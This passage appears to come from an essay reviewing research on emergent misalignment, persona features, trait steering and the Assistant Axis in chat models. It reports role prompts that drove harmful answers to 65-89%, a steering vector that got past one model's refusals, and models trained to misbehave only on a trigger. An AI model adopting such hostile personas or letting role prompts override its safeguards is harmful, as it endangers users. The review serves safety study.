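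In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) tested 53 traits in two open chat models, Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. They called a trait natural if the model already showed it strongly, steerable if the model showed it less but steering raised its score by at least 10 points out of 100, and intractable if steering failed or they could not extract a vector for it. Impoliteness and sarcasm were steerable in both models. Of the 19 general personality traits, 16 were steerable in Qwen but only 7 in gpt-oss, where the other 12 were either natural or intractable.

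The usual method could not produce an evil vector for gpt-oss because the model refused to write the examples needed to calculate one. Zeng and colleagues then took a vector from a further-trained version of the model and applied it to the unmodified version. This made the unmodified model express the trait, which an instruction to be evil had not done, although the model still sometimes refused in its written reasoning. *PERSONA*, a 2026 study of combining trait vectors, reports similar but milder resistance, in which traits that conflict with safety training, such as being self-interested, stayed weak even under strong steering.

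### The "toxic persona" and the texts that activate it

OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* set out to explain a 2025 finding by Betley and colleagues. After they trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, the model gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. The OpenAI researchers produced the same effect by training GPT-4o on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance.

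To see what had changed inside the model, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks each activation into a few components, called features, from a very large set. Each feature has its own direction. From 2.1 million features in GPT-4o, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after the bad training and steered the model with each one. The "toxic persona" feature had the strongest effect. Steering towards it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and steering away from it made the misaligned versions behave better.

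The web texts that most activated this feature were usually quotations from morally questionable characters. Several of the next strongest features responded to sarcasm, including long passages of joke advice, sarcastic lines in fan fiction and scathing reviews. Novelists and reviewers often write such things under their own names. A model could pick up an abusive manner from text whose authors are easy to identify, as with GPT-1, which learned only from books.

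However, the researchers searched for these examples in WebText, which consists of pages that Reddit users linked to. It probably contains few imageboard posts, so the feature may respond to 4chan posts even though none appear among the top examples. Running the posts in Papasavva and colleagues' /pol/ dataset through the same tool would be a better test.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues looked for similar features in four open chat models and searched a million web documents for text that activated those features. They counted an answer as misaligned if a judge model scored it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

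| Model | Strongest feature | Misaligned answers when steered | Highest rate after harmful training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Harmful jailbreak persona | 62.1% | 35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Prescriptive gender morality | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Propagandistic praise | 24.6% | 22.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Machiavellian strategist | 16.3% | 24.6% |

For Gemma and Llama, the last column of the table uses the models trained on bad medical advice. Training on dangerous security advice produced somewhat higher rates of 27.1% in Llama and 26.7% in Qwen. Only about a fifth of the features that Vetter and colleagues selected could induce misalignment, but features picked at random from the same pool almost never did.

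In their summary, Vetter and colleagues list the lower figures for Llama and Qwen as maximums, but their detailed results include the higher ones. By the higher figures, steering outdid harmful training only in the two Gemma models.

The documents that most strongly activated these features were mostly blogs, opinion posts on political or moral subjects, and fan pages about fictional characters. Many described villains or people who control others. The sarcasm features responded to mockery on almost any topic. The results don't separate signed blogs from unsigned ones, so they link the features to villainy and mockery but not to anonymity.

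How a model speaks and how it behaves seem to be linked in at least one of these models. Vetter and colleagues took a version of Gemma 2 that had become misaligned through training on bad medical advice, and steered it towards a feature for polite expressions of uncertainty. Its rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.5% to 1.25%. In Llama, steering towards a feature for claiming to be an assistant reduced the rate from 22.9% to 1.7%. These are among the best results from many features, and a language model labelled the features by reading example texts. Still, the results make it more plausible that a cue that removes a model's polite phrasing could also affect how it treats people.

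### What emergent misalignment says about shared traits

Training a model to write insecure code can also make it behave badly in other settings, so its conduct in one setting is not independent of its conduct in others. The OpenAI researchers think the effect spreads because the training amplifies a character who would write such code and also behave badly elsewhere. This resembles changing the weights of the mixture described earlier so that a hostile source becomes more probable in every context.

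The change can also be easy to reverse. Training on about 120 examples of secure code reduced GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers to 0.1%. This suggests that the bad training made a different character more likely without destroying the usual one.

However, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment spread unevenly across questions, and that the model's activations for a question before the narrow training partly predicted how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. Other researchers have trained models to misbehave only when a trigger is present. A trait can therefore spread well beyond the subject it was trained on and still depend on a cue.

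When Vetter and colleagues trained models on harmful human-written documents that strongly activated the features, the models mostly became incoherent rather than misaligned. Training on questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote from the same material raised misalignment to as much as 10.8%, with few incoherent answers. One explanation they offer is that the training attaches an existing character to the assistant's role. If so, learning to answer users as a villain matters more than reading about villains in pretraining. But the questions and answers differed from the documents in both format and machine-written style, so the experiment can't show which difference was responsible.

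### How far a model moves from its default character

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured how far a model had moved from its usual character, rather than looking for a hostile one, in *The Assistant Axis*. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, such as consultant, jester and ghost, and averaged the activations for each role. The Assistant Axis is the direction from the average of these roles to the model's default manner. It closely matched the main way the roles differed, with evaluators and consultants near the default and bards and tricksters far from it.

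In Llama, the traits least like the default assistant included edgy, petty, sarcastic and flippant, which would suit many imageboard posts. But a model may be able to become more casual while remaining the Assistant. In Gemma, the second main difference between roles ran from informal ones, such as bartender and podcaster, to systematic ones, and the default assistant was at neither extreme.

Lu and colleagues tested role prompts that cast the model as someone likely to comply with a harmful request. With these prompts, the models gave harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when they received the request alone. Steering the models towards the Assistant direction significantly reduced harmful answers, and the models often gave a harmless answer instead of refusing. Steering away from it slightly increased harmful answers. Role prompts could therefore override the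 models' usual good behaviour, which depended partly on the Assistant direction.

In a further test, the models answered a harmless question in one of the 275 roles and then received a harmful request. The first answer's distance from the Assistant was only moderately correlated with harm in the second (0.39 to 0.52), accounting for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. It seems that leaving the default character makes harmful answers possible, and that the new character determines whether the model gives them.

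Models also drifted away from the Assistant in ordinary conversations. Lu and colleagues had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The models stayed close to the Assistant when helping with code or writing, but drifted when users discussed emotional problems or questioned them about their own nature. Requests for a specific authorial voice also caused drift. None of the four subjects involved a hostile forum, so the experiment doesn't show how far a model would drift in a thread of insults.

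The latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in a model's position on the axis. If the latest message matters most, an ordinary question should quickly return a model to the Assistant persona after an abusive thread. However, messages in the same conversation tend to be alike, so this result may partly reflect the influence of earlier messages. Switching abruptly from a hostile thread to a recipe request would separate the effect of the latest message from that of earlier ones.

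Lu and colleagues also tested a way to prevent drift. Whenever an activation fell below a set level on the Assistant Axis, they raised it to that level. In Qwen and Llama, this cut harmful answers to the role prompts by nearly 60% without reducing scores on tests of general ability. Since the original rates were at least 65%, more than a quarter must still have been harmful. The Assistant Axis evidently captures only part of what keeps these models from causing harm.

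### Reading the writer from a model's activations

A model can respond to whether an author is accountable only if it represents something about the author. *It's How You Ask* (2026) tested Llama 3.2 3B on prompts written in a style associated with men or women and signed with a name associated with either. A probe identified the style with 98.8% accuracy but the gender of the name with only 71.7%, where guessing would give 50%.

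This might mean that models rely more on how people write than on who they claim to be, which would fit the weak effects of plain statements about identity. It could also result from the probe's use of an average over the whole prompt. Style affects many words, while a name appears once at the end, so averaging would dilute the name even if the model relied on it heavily. The study also concerns gender, and a named writer is not necessarily accountable.

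Two other studies take precautions that a search for venue or accountability would also need, since imageboard posts and encyclopedia comments differ in many superficial ways. *A Universal Vibe?* (2026) looks for features of informal language in Gemma 2 9B by comparing the same word in its slang and literal senses, so that word choice alone can't distinguish the two. *Represented but misread* (2026) trains probes to detect information about authorship and compares them with simple classifiers that see only the text's letters, words and punctuation. A probe that does no better than these classifiers may have detected only surface features of the text.

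None of these studies isolates a direction for accountability. The impolite vector comes from comparing rude answers with polite ones, the toxic persona feature responds to a type of character, and the Assistant Axis comes from comparing a default character with other roles. To find such a direction, researchers would need pairs of prompts with the same comment on the same site, differing only in whether others could trace its author. They would then need to steer the model along that direction while it answered unrelated neutral posts. If its answers became ruder, that would mean the model had linked being untraceable with incivility.

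### Why a retained ability doesn't settle the question

This research doesn't show that a chat model's civility is a thin layer over its real, abusive character. The encyclopedia editor from the bridge example knows the word "moron" and could use it convincingly, but that doesn't make her courtesy false. A model also needs to represent insults to recognise harassment, summarise a hostile thread or write a believable bully. Removing that ability would make the model less useful and might not make it more civil.

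Steering shows what a model can do, but not how easily a prompt would make the model do it. It inserts a change that a context cue would normally have to cause, and that change can be stronger than any that occurs in ordinary use. In gpt-oss, for example, steering could produce an evil manner that the model would not adopt when told to. The role prompts in Lu and colleagues' experiments are more worrying because they changed the models' conduct through words alone.

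The strength of the cue therefore matters more than whether the model can still write abuse. A researcher who tests a model with increasingly hostile posts could also measure how clearly its activations identify the forum and how far they move in the impolite direction. In a model disposed to be civil, the first measure should rise while the second changes only a little, though the model might adopt the forum's slang. If both measures rose together until the model wrote abuse, its earlier civility would have depended on its not yet having identified the forum.
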